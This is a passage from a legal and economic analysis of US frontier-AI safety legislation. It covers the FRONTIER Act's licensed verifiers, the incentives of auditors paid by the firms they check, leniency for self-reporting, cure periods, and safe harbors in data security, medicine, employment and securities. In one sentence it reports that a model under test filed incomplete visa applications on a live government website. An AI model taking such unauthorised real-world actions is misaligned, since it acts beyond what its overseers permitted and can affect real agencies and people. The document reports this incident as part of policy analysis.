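The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of review. It began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released on June 4, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Seven weeks later, they and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. OpenAI supports its independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). One sponsor wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to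 add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's "large" developers would hire an auditor every year to report whether they had "substantially complied" with their own frameworks, which is essentially the Illinois audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, explains that the verifier would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk when followed properly. A verifier could therefore object to a protocol that promised only a written test.

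An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Like California's certifiers, each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how its methods would keep up with the technology. The plan would also explain how the verifier would prescribe corrections and check that developers had made them. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, whereas the original SB 813 left the standards to each certifier.

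### How much risk the standard allows

The verifier would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

The bill's test compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, whereas the Hand formula compares the cost of each precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. A very useful model could therefore pass the bill's test without cheap precautions. In the earlier economic example, a model brought $50 million to its developer and $200 million to other people, and its expected harm was $100 million if the developer took no care. That model would pass because its benefits outweigh its risk, even though spending $30 million on care would have reduced the expected harm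 by $70 million.

The test also allows more risk as models become more useful. A model that brought $20 billion in benefits could pass with a 1 in 10 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, since the expected harm would be $10 billion. The bill does not define "anticipated benefits", and developers would have an incentive to estimate them generously. Verifiers might respond by requiring the benefits to exceed the expected harm by a wide margin, because the mitigation has to "ensure" that the benefits are greater. The Under Secretary could also require affordable precautions through the minimum requirements for frameworks. But under the bill itself, verifiers are to recommend only the corrections needed to reach the acceptable level, so they would have no clear basis for recommending more once a model had passed.

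A better test would require both that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost. A verifier would find the second part easier to apply, because it could compare the cost of a volunteer trial with what the trial might reveal, and would not need to estimate the value of the whole model.

### When a developer rejects the verifier's advice

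The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would prevent the developer from suppressing a finished report, though not from lobbying the verifier while it was writing one. The report would identify any weaknesses and recommend corrective action. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report.

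The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching duties such as retaining a verifier, giving it access, answering its reports and publishing them, but not for failing to carry out the verifier's recommendations.

Suppose the verifier finds the written test inadequate and recommends a volunteer trial. The developer replies on time that it will change one question in the written test but will not run the trial. The verifier calls this inadequate, and the developer passes that opinion on. The developer has probably met all its obligations under the verification section, and can keep selling the model. The bill instructs the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that instruction appears in a list of rules about verifiers and their licenses, and it carries no penalty for developers.

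The Commerce Department could suspend the model only if the catastrophic risk were imminent. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps earlier. Congress could do this by penalizing a developer that did not carry out a verifier's recommendation, unless it persuaded the Under Secretary that the recommendation was unnecessary.

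Publicity would still put some pressure on developers. They would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular assessment report, so customers could learn that a verifier had found a serious weakness. But the bill would not require them to publish the verifier's later opinion of their response.

### What the developer gets

The bill does not give developers a safe harbor, a defense or a presumption of reasonable care for passing an assessment. If a model passed its assessment and later injured someone, the developer could offer the report as evidence of care, but the court could still find the developer negligent. An unfavorable report could be strong evidence for the victims, particularly if the developer had rejected the recommended correction.

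The bill would give developers some protection from other parts of government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the procedure for emergency orders. The bill would also block state laws that impose new transparency, outside audit or incident reporting obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Generally applicable laws would remain in force, so victims could still sue for negligence.

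The June draft proposed blocking state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's restriction covers fewer kinds of law but has no end date. It would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would not have to publish a federal framework until a year later. During that year, California could not enforce SB 53's framework requirement unless courts read the word "new" to spare existing state laws. Assessments by verifiers would start even later, because very large developers would have at least a year to retain a verifier after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on clients. If no suitable organization applied for a license, the assessments would never start, but states still could not require their own.

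As drafted, the bill would give developers relief from state rules even if no one had checked their models. Congress could fix this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement took effect.

### Would an immune verifier be strict?

The verifiers themselves would get much stronger protection, since the victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification and in disregard of a great and obvious risk. Victims therefore could not sue a verifier that approved a weak protocol because it had barely read it, or even one that lied, if the resulting cyberattack did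 $5 billion in damage but injured nobody.

There is a reasonable argument for giving verifiers some protection from liability. A verifier might earn a few million dollars a year from a client and face billions in claims over one mistake. Without protection, few organizations would take the work, and those that did might refuse to approve anything. But immunity removes one of the ordinary reasons to be careful. The bill prohibits a verifier from knowingly misrepresenting its findings but sets no fine for doing so. Other federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a government agency.

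A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if they found that models the verifier had approved did not achieve acceptable levels of mitigation, even if nobody had been harmed. The verifier could keep its license by proving that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the problem remained only because the developer had not made the correction. This is in effect an affirmative defense, and it is well designed because the verifier must report a danger to use it.

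Whether the threat works depends partly on how much the verifier needs its clients. Suppose it has three clients, makes $5 million a year in profit from each, and expects to keep them for ten years. Ignoring interest, each client is worth $50 million and the license is worth $150 million. The verifier then finds a serious weakness at one client, which will switch verifiers if the weakness is reported. Reporting it would cost the verifier $50 million. Concealing it would cost $150 million if the Under Secretary found out, so concealment pays if the chance of being caught is below one in three.

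A verifier with only one client has even less reason to be strict. Reporting the weakness would cost it the same $50 million as losing its license, so it would gain financially by concealing the weakness if there were any chance of escaping discovery. Only a few companies would be large enough to need a licensed verifier, so some verifiers might well have a single client. The bill does not restrict developers from changing verifiers after a bad report.

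Removing the immunity would not change this calculation much. Suppose concealing the weakness raises the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. If the verifier has $100 million to lose, the threat of a lawsuit adds only $400,000 to the expected cost of concealment. Even if it could pay the full $10 billion, the threat would add $40 million, still less than the client is worth. Immunity for willful misconduct is hard to justify, but the greater problem is that the developer chooses the verifier and can replace it.

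### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar problem with pollution audits. Industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing business. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

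The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, selected at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles such as soot and dust. The repeated measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests the auditors had invented or adjusted them. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement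 didn't come only from replacing dishonest people.

In response, the plants cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

The FRONTIER Act adopts few of these changes:

| Change in Gujarat | Closest rule in the FRONTIER Act |
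|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None, since the developer chooses among licensed verifiers |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | None, though the Under Secretary must make rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding |
| Repeated measurements for a random sample | The Under Secretary may order a repeat assessment but does not have to |
| Pay based on accuracy | No bonus, but a verifier can lose its license for missing a weakness |

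The bill also prohibits financial ties between the developer and the auditor that conducts its yearly compliance audit, as well as payments that depend on the result. These rules prevent obvious bribes, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again. In Illinois, the developer also hires its own auditor. SB 813 let developers choose among certifiers, although McNerney's amendments would have added rules on conflicts of interest and required certifiers to disclose their income from certification.

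A central fund would be the easiest of the Gujarat changes to copy. Large developers already pay a registration fee under the FRONTIER Act, and the Under Secretary could collect the cost of verification the same way. Random assignment would be harder because there are only a few verifiers, and each might need months to understand a developer's systems. But the Under Secretary could assign each verifier for a fixed term, such as three years, and bar the developer from replacing it during that time. The verifier in the earlier calculation would then no longer lose $50 million by reporting the weakness.

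Repeat checks would be less reliable than in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney with a meter, because two competent verifiers could honestly disagree about a model's danger. A second verifier could still discover that the first had missed a category of risk or had never examined the test records. The Under Secretary could use the power to order repeat assessments for this purpose, preferably by selecting developers at random and sending a different verifier.

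Making reports more honest reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator could punish the worst polluters, sometimes by closing their plants. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could reject the recommendations of an equally honest report without a penalty, unless the danger was already imminent.

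## When protection is extended or withdrawn: self-reports, cure periods and known danger

A developer's staff will often find a fault before a verifier does, because they work with its systems every day and the verifier sees them only a few times a year. Some laws encourage companies to come forward by reducing the penalty for faults they report or repair. Other laws take a defense away from a company that knew its conduct was dangerous. Both kinds of rule depend on what the developer finds out, so they also affect how hard it looks for faults.

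### Why a smaller penalty can deter as well as a large one

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the economic argument for leniency in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company that hides a violation might escape punishment. If the state offers a guaranteed penalty for confessing that is slightly below the average penalty for hiding, counting violators who are never caught, violators will confess and still pay almost as much on average as before.

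Suppose that the penalty for releasing a model without the promised tests is $50 million and the state catches one violator in five. Hiding a violation then costs $10 million on average, so a developer will confess if the penalty for doing so is $9 million. Suppose also that companies release 100 models a year, 30 of them in violation, and each investigation costs $1 million. Without self-reports, the state has to investigate 20 releases at random to catch one violator in five. If the 30 violators report themselves, it can investigate one in five of the other 70, which takes 14 investigations and saves $6 million. Anyone thinking of hiding a violation still faces a one-in-five chance of being caught.

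Only a few companies build frontier models, so the savings on investigations from self-reporting would be modest. Repairing harm sooner matters more. Robert Innes pointed out in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999) that violators who come forward can repair the damage early, whereas those who hide tend to leave it until they are caught.

Forgiving too much weakens the incentive to comply. If developers who reported themselves paid nothing, one could skip the tests, release the model, confess and keep the profits. Leniency also gives developers little reason to report when the penalty is small. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, so a developer with a one in five chance of being caught would expect to pay at most $200,000 on average for hiding a violation. If confessing would cost $5 million in sales, or give injured people evidence for a lawsuit, the developer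 will stay silent even if the state waives the whole penalty.

### Cure periods and the EPA's audit policy

A cure period lets a company avoid penalties by fixing a violation after the state has caught it. Under Texas's HB 149, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and cannot sue if, within 60 days, the company fixes the violation, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable.

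This is a sensible way to treat a small company that misunderstood a new law, but it gives nobody a reason to look for their own violations. Suppose the same rule applied to the volunteer trial in the earlier example, and that $3 million of the trial's $4 million cost came from delaying the release. The developer could release the model immediately, wait for the attorney general's letter and then run the trial for $1 million. If no letter came, it would save all $4 million.

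The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audit policy, which dates from 1995, is better designed. A company that reports its own violation can avoid the part of the civil penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offense. The company must have found the violation through an audit or a similar system, and before the government or anyone else was likely to find it. Violations found through legally required monitoring do not qualify. The company has 21 days to report the violation and usually 60 days to correct it. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger.

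The EPA can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the law. In the example, that would include the $3 million the developer saved by avoiding the delay. A developer that skipped the trial on purpose could also hardly claim that an audit had discovered the violation, since it already knew about it.

An earlier EPA program shows that companies will pay to resolve past violations. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to report evidence that a product poses a substantial risk, and in 1991 the agency suspected them of withholding studies. It offered fixed penalties for late reports, capped at $1 million per company. More than 100 companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. The size of the response also suggests that the duty to report had worked poorly on its own.

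### Did the self-reporters improve?

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, compared industrial facilities that had reported themselves under the audit policy with similar ones that had not. The self-reporters went on to have fewer violations and fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Regulators also shifted inspections away from them, which Toffel and Short concluded was justified.

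The facilities chose whether to report, so managers who were already improving may have been more willing to do so. Other studies by the same researchers show how much the results depended on enforcement. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) found that companies under heavy surveillance were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves, and that those with poor records were less likely to keep it.

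Serious violations may also stay hidden. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically minor, often faults in reporting or record-keeping. Under a similar program, AI developers could disclose many late filings but very few alarming test results.

### The White House recommendation of November 2026

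*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

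A month later, the task force urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" if they voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a CSIS newsletter, describes this as relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. The task force reportedly argued that existing security standards may be outdated now that AI has made attackers more capable.

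Other accounts describe a much broader offer. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, presents the offer as relief for AI companies that disclose critical incidents. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, reports that the task force encouraged agencies not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. In the Hugging Face case, the narrow version would help Hugging Face, while the broad one would help OpenAI.

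The narrow version has better support. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story based on an administration statement, treats AI developers and critical infrastructure providers separately. At the November 12 meeting, officials discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. They also discussed how infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could come forward "without fear of legal consequences". An AI developer could still qualify under the narrow version if someone attacked its own systems.

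Under either version, the recommendation gives companies little certainty. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) noted the day after the meeting that Reuters had described possible approaches but no new legal protection. A federal task force also cannot stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing. A company deciding whether to report would want to know if "flexibility" means a smaller penalty or none, and whether an agency could use the report against it after the 12 months. Existing protection is also uncertain, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability for specified monitoring and sharing of threat information, is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

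Emergent calls the recommendation a reversal of the October warning. If the recommendation covered developers, Kaplow and Shavell's argument would require both the leniency and the warning, because leniency attracts reports only if developers risk a penalty for concealment. But the warning did not specify a penalty, so developers could not compare reporting with concealment.

The meaning of "good faith" would also matter. In October, Anthropic reported to the government that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, some as early as May. According to The Express Tribune, AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. The EPA's conditions would exclude most late reports and any made after outsiders found the problem.

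Besides requiring a report, an agency could make cooperation with an independent investigation a condition of leniency, as the EPA requires companies to cooperate with its own inquiries. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that current rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations. For example, OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the EU's reporting rules do not require an outside investigation.

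### When there is nothing left to cure

A developer can often repair a fault in a model that runs on its own computers by withdrawing the model, adding a filter or blocking certain users. It cannot do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can use to run the model. People will have made copies, and they can remove safeguards by training the model further. SB 1047's good-faith-error clause, which required a developer to stop operating a misjudged model, would have achieved little once the weights were public.

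The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in regulation. A cure period would widen that gap if it treated the missing test as the fault to be cured. The developer could publish the weights, run the volunteer trial within 60 days of a notice and prove that it had completed every test, even if the trial found the model dangerous. Harm from a closed model can also be irreversible if someone obtains instructions for a weapon before the developer withdraws the model.

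Legislators could limit penalty-free cures to faults that a company can undo, such as a late report or a missing section of a protocol. Texas's HB 149 partly does this by setting separate penalties for curable and incurable violations, but it leaves the courts to decide which violations are curable.

But denying all leniency when a cure is impossible would be a mistake. If a developer that confesses to releasing dangerous weights pays the full $50 million, it will prefer to hide the danger at an average cost of $10 million. The state would still benefit from a report, because companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for the relevant sequences and software companies could patch the flaws the model can exploit. Reducing the penalty to $9 million for developers that confess would preserve the incentive to report. The EPA's policy excludes the most serious violations, so it is a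 poor model for AI in this respect.

### Following the protocol after a bad result

Exceptions for known danger address cases where a developer meets every condition of a safe harbor but has evidence that the conditions are inadequate. Suppose a law protects developers that follow their published protocols, and one company's protocol requires only a written test of biological knowledge. The model passes, but the company's researchers also run a volunteer trial on their own initiative and measure the same 30-point increase in novices' success as in the earlier example. The protocol does not cover this result, and the company releases the model.

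The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects public companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. One part of this safe harbor has an *actual knowledge* exception, under which investors can still win if they prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false or misleading. If the company made the forecast, investors must prove that an executive officer who made or approved it knew this.

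A similar exception would remove the AI developer's protection if its executives understood that the trial showed a serious danger. If only the researchers had seen the result, the company might keep its protection, so executives would have a reason not to ask for details. Even executives who had read everything could argue that a trial with 30 people in each group did not give them knowledge, because knowledge of a risk comes in degrees, unlike knowledge that a sales forecast is false. Legislators could avoid this dispute by withdrawing protection when specified evidence, such as a measured increase of more than 20 percentage points, exists anywhere in the company.

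Another part of the securities law would be dangerous to copy. It protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, and several courts have held that this protection applies whatever the speaker knew. Under a similar rule, an AI developer might try to protect itself by stating that tests can miss some risks. But in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court reasoned that a warning is not meaningful if it is misleading in light of what has already happened. A developer whose test has found a risk should not be protected by a warning that tests might miss one.

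Under copyright law, a website can lose protection by ignoring warning signs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 says that a website that stores users' files does not owe damages for files that infringe copyright if it meets certain conditions. One is that it must not know about the infringement or be aware of facts that make it apparent. If it becomes aware, it keeps its protection by removing the material quickly. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a warning sign counts only if the website is aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. Knowing generally that many users infringe copyright isn't enough.

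The result of the volunteer trial would clearly count as a warning sign. Even without the trial, so might a memo from one of the virologists describing a particular answer that would help a novice. The developer could keep its protection by acting quickly, for example by withdrawing the model until it had fixed the problem. It therefore risks less by discovering a problem than it would under a rule that ended protection as soon as it knew. But copyright law does not require hosts to monitor their sites for infringement. That may be reasonable when a host has billions of files and copyright owners can search them, but outsiders cannot search a developer's unreleased test results.

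A *recklessness* exception, like the one in SB 3444, depends on the size of the risk as well as on what the developer knew. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court observed that civil law generally treats people as reckless if they act despite an unjustifiably high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". Covering obvious risks helps victims when a developer ignored its experts, though some statutes and courts require actual awareness. In the example, a developer that added a filter before release could argue that it took the risk seriously, even if the filter did not work well.

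An exception for *fraud on the regulator* removes protection from a company that obtained it by lying or by withholding required information. Texas, for example, presumes that drug companies are not liable for inadequate warnings if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the warnings, but makes an exception for companies that misled the agency. Under such a rule, the AI developer would lose its protection if it had to give a verifier all its test results and left out the volunteer trial. It would keep it if it disclosed the trial and the verifier did nothing, or if no rule required the disclosure.

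A legislature must also decide who can find that fraud occurred. In *Lofton v. McNeil* (2012), a federal appeals court refused to let a family rely on the Texas exception because the FDA itself had not found fraud. Another appeals court had allowed victims to use a similar exception in Michigan's law. If state law protected developers that a federal agency had approved, victims could face the same obstacle unless Congress expressly let courts decide whether fraud occurred.

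The table shows how each exception would probably apply to a developer that followed its protocol. In the last column, nobody ran the trial, but a virologist sent management a specific warning.

| Exception | Executives read the trial result | Only researchers read it | No trial, but a specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Protection lost if they understood the danger | Probably kept if only executives' knowledge counts | Probably kept |
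| Warning signs | Lost unless the developer acted quickly | Depends on whose awareness counts | Probably lost unless the developer acted quickly |
| Recklessness | Probably lost | Uncertain | Lost if the danger was obvious |
| Fraud on the regulator | Lost only if the developer hid a result it had to disclose | Same | Lost only if it hid a warning it had to disclose |

### The incentive not to look

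A safe harbor that ends once the developer knows of a danger discourages tests that could reveal one. SB 3444's immunity would have had this effect. Suppose the volunteer trial costs $4 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a serious danger, in which case the developer loses its protection and has to withdraw the model at a cost of $100 million. Running the trial then costs the developer $14 million on average, while skipping it costs nothing and keeps the safe harbor in place.

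The public would want the trial. If a dangerous model adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe, releasing it adds $500 million of expected harm. A 10 percent chance of avoiding that is worth $50 million, far more than the trial's average cost.

Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but this would not help much here. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A developer that puts the chance of a serious danger at 10 percent does not meet the first condition.

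A duty to disclose bad results can discourage companies from looking for them. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell showed in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that companies have more reason to investigate their products when they can keep bad results to themselves. But consumers still need to know those results, so secrecy is a poor solution for catastrophic risks.

A duty to test directly counters the incentive to skip trials. In the example, if the state notices every skipped trial, a penalty of more than $14 million makes running the trial cheaper than skipping it. The state will also find it easier to check whether a developer ran a trial than to prove what its executives knew. Product liability law already imposes such a duty. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a worker who became fatally ill from asbestos insulation.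 The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products, so their own failure to investigate was no defense.

A legislature could combine such a duty with the copyright rule, so that a developer that found a danger would keep its protection if it reported the danger and acted promptly. The legislature could also let courts presume that a skipped test would have shown a serious danger, unless the developer proved otherwise. Without that presumption, a developer might skip the test and accept the penalty to avoid learning of a danger.

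The duty would also have to cover the quality of the test. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could run the volunteer trial with five people in each group. If the model raised novices' success rate from 20 to 50 percent, a trial that small would show a statistically significant difference only about 7 percent of the time.

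## What happened when other fields adopted safe harbors

A developer may satisfy a badly written duty to test by running a trial too small to find anything. Lawmakers have had similar trouble in data security, medicine, employment, securities trading and corporate crime, where rules reduce liability for people who follow a prescribed practice. The lessons for AI legislators depend on how closely each practice was linked to the harm, whether outsiders could observe the practice, how large the threatened penalty was, and whether anyone kept the rule up to date.

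### Data security

In 2018, Ohio became the first state to give companies a defense against lawsuits over data breaches, according to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*. Under *Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code, a company qualifies for the defense if it creates, maintains and complies with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 standards. It can then defeat a tort claim that its poor security caused the breach. Customers can still sue for breach of contract.

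The required conduct is reasonably linked to the harm, since the frameworks reflect long experience of how intruders get in. But the statute lets a company adjust its program to its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data, so a court still has to decide whether the program was good enough. A company that can prove its program was good enough would often win an ordinary negligence case too. The defense adds the most protection when a company followed its framework but the framework omitted the precaution that would have stopped the breach.

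Outsiders usually can't see a company's security program until they sue. The threat of a lawsuit is also uncertain, because victims of data theft often struggle to prove that the theft injured them. Ohio did better at keeping its standards current, since companies have one year to conform to a revised framework or lose the defense.

Utah passed a similar law in March 2021, the second of its kind according to the law firm Connell Foley. A company can't use Utah's defense if the breach resulted from a threat that it had actual notice of and failed to act on in reasonable time. Connecticut protects companies only from punitive damages. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed a broader bill in 2024, objecting that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

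No one appears to have published a count of how often companies have used Ohio's defense. Even a full count would not show whether the law prevents breaches, because a company that improved its security and avoided a breach would never need the defense. A researcher could compare breaches in Ohio with those in neighboring states, but national companies tend to use the same systems everywhere. Breach statistics also include only the breaches that companies discover, and a company with better security may discover more of them.

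### Medicine

In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in a few specialties defend themselves against malpractice claims by showing they had followed state-adopted guidelines. Patients could not use the guidelines as evidence against a doctor who had not followed them. AI developers have no such protection if they do not follow their published safety protocols.

Doctors seem to have used the defense very rarely. The states that tried such programs saw no apparent effect on claims and let them lapse. But Maine is a small state with few malpractice suits, so even a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. In 2010, a review for MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, still listed guideline safe harbors among the less tested reforms.

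*Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia et al., 2014) examined malpractice claims that closed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009, and estimated how each would have ended if doctors who followed guidelines had been protected. *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability* (Becker's ASC) reports that the outcome would have changed in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of claims. Healthcare Dive gives the result as three claims out of 970, or 0.3 percent. The figures don't match, but by either one, the rule would have made almost no difference to who won.

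The main reason is that lawsuits and guidelines tend to concern different things. A guideline may specify which drug to give after a heart attack, but the patient may be suing because a doctor misread a scan or a nurse gave ten times the correct dose. A safe harbor can't protect anyone in a dispute that its conditions don't address.

The Oregon estimate holds doctors' behavior constant, so it can't show whether a safe harbor would have led more of them to follow the guidelines. Kachalia and colleagues thought that greater adherence might be the larger benefit. This is plausible because many guidelines rest on clinical trials, and the patient's record usually shows whether the doctor followed them. But insurers pay most malpractice awards, so doctors have less financial incentive to comply. A state program also has to adopt each revised guideline, or it will protect doctors who use outdated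 treatments.

### Employment

Employers facing discrimination claims often point to their anti-discrimination policies. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense in some cases of harassment by supervisors. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. The Court did not hold that having a policy was enough to establish the defense.

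*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec 2003) reports that many lower courts came close to doing so. In one case, a federal appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency that had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. In another, an employee of the Publix supermarket chain had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company did not know about the harassment, because she had not used the channels its policy specified.

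*When organizations rule*, by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, argues that employers' policies become symbols of compliance with antidiscrimination law, first inside organizations and later in the courts. The law is vague, so personnel managers and lawyers recommend policies and grievance procedures that look like compliance, and other employers copy them. Once the policies are common, judges begin to treat them as a sign of fairness, which gives employers another reason to adopt them. The paper calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations subject to a law help to determine what it requires.

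Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, studied a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They used logistic regression to estimate how different factors were related to the odds of an employer winning. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the existence of a policy without examining whether it worked.

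Judges' reliance on the policies may not have caused the employers' victories, since a judge who already thinks a claim is weak may mention the policy as one more reason to reject it. The sample also excludes disputes that settled before any judge wrote an opinion, and it doesn't measure how much discrimination occurred in the workplaces. So the research gives good evidence that judges treat policies as proof, but it can't show that the policies fail.

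Other research on that question was inconclusive when Krawiec reviewed it. She cites a survey by Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn of 20 studies of diversity training. Many of the studies found that training made people more aware of diversity, but there was little evidence that it changed their behavior. It is far easier for an outsider to read a company's policy and count its training sessions than to find out how managers treat complaints.

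Many of these judges were supposed to weigh a policy along with other evidence, not apply a formal safe harbor, but some came to treat the policy as decisive. The same could happen in AI cases under a provision like SB 1047's list of factors, which made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant but not conclusive. A judge who can't assess a model's danger may give too much weight to a long and professional protocol.

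### Preset trading plans

U.S. law prohibits executives from trading their company's shares while they know important information that the public does not. Executives nearly always have such information, so they could rarely sell shares safely. In the early 2000s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed this with Rule 10b5-1, which gives executives an affirmative defense if they trade under a plan made in advance. The executive has to adopt the plan in good faith, without inside information, and fix the amounts, prices and dates of the trades or a formula for them. Information the executive learns later should therefore not affect the trades.

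The original rule required no delay between adopting a plan and trading, and it let executives cancel their plans. Suppose an executive plans to sell 100,000 shares at about $50 shortly before an announcement that is equally likely to move the price to $60 or $40. If the executive then learns that the news is good, they can cancel the plan and sell at $60 after the announcement. If the news is bad, they can let the plan sell at $50. The executive receives an average of $55 a share instead of $50, or $500,000 more in total. Canceling a sale is not a trade, so it does not by itself break the ban on insider trading, although a pattern of cancellations could cast doubt on the executive's good faith.

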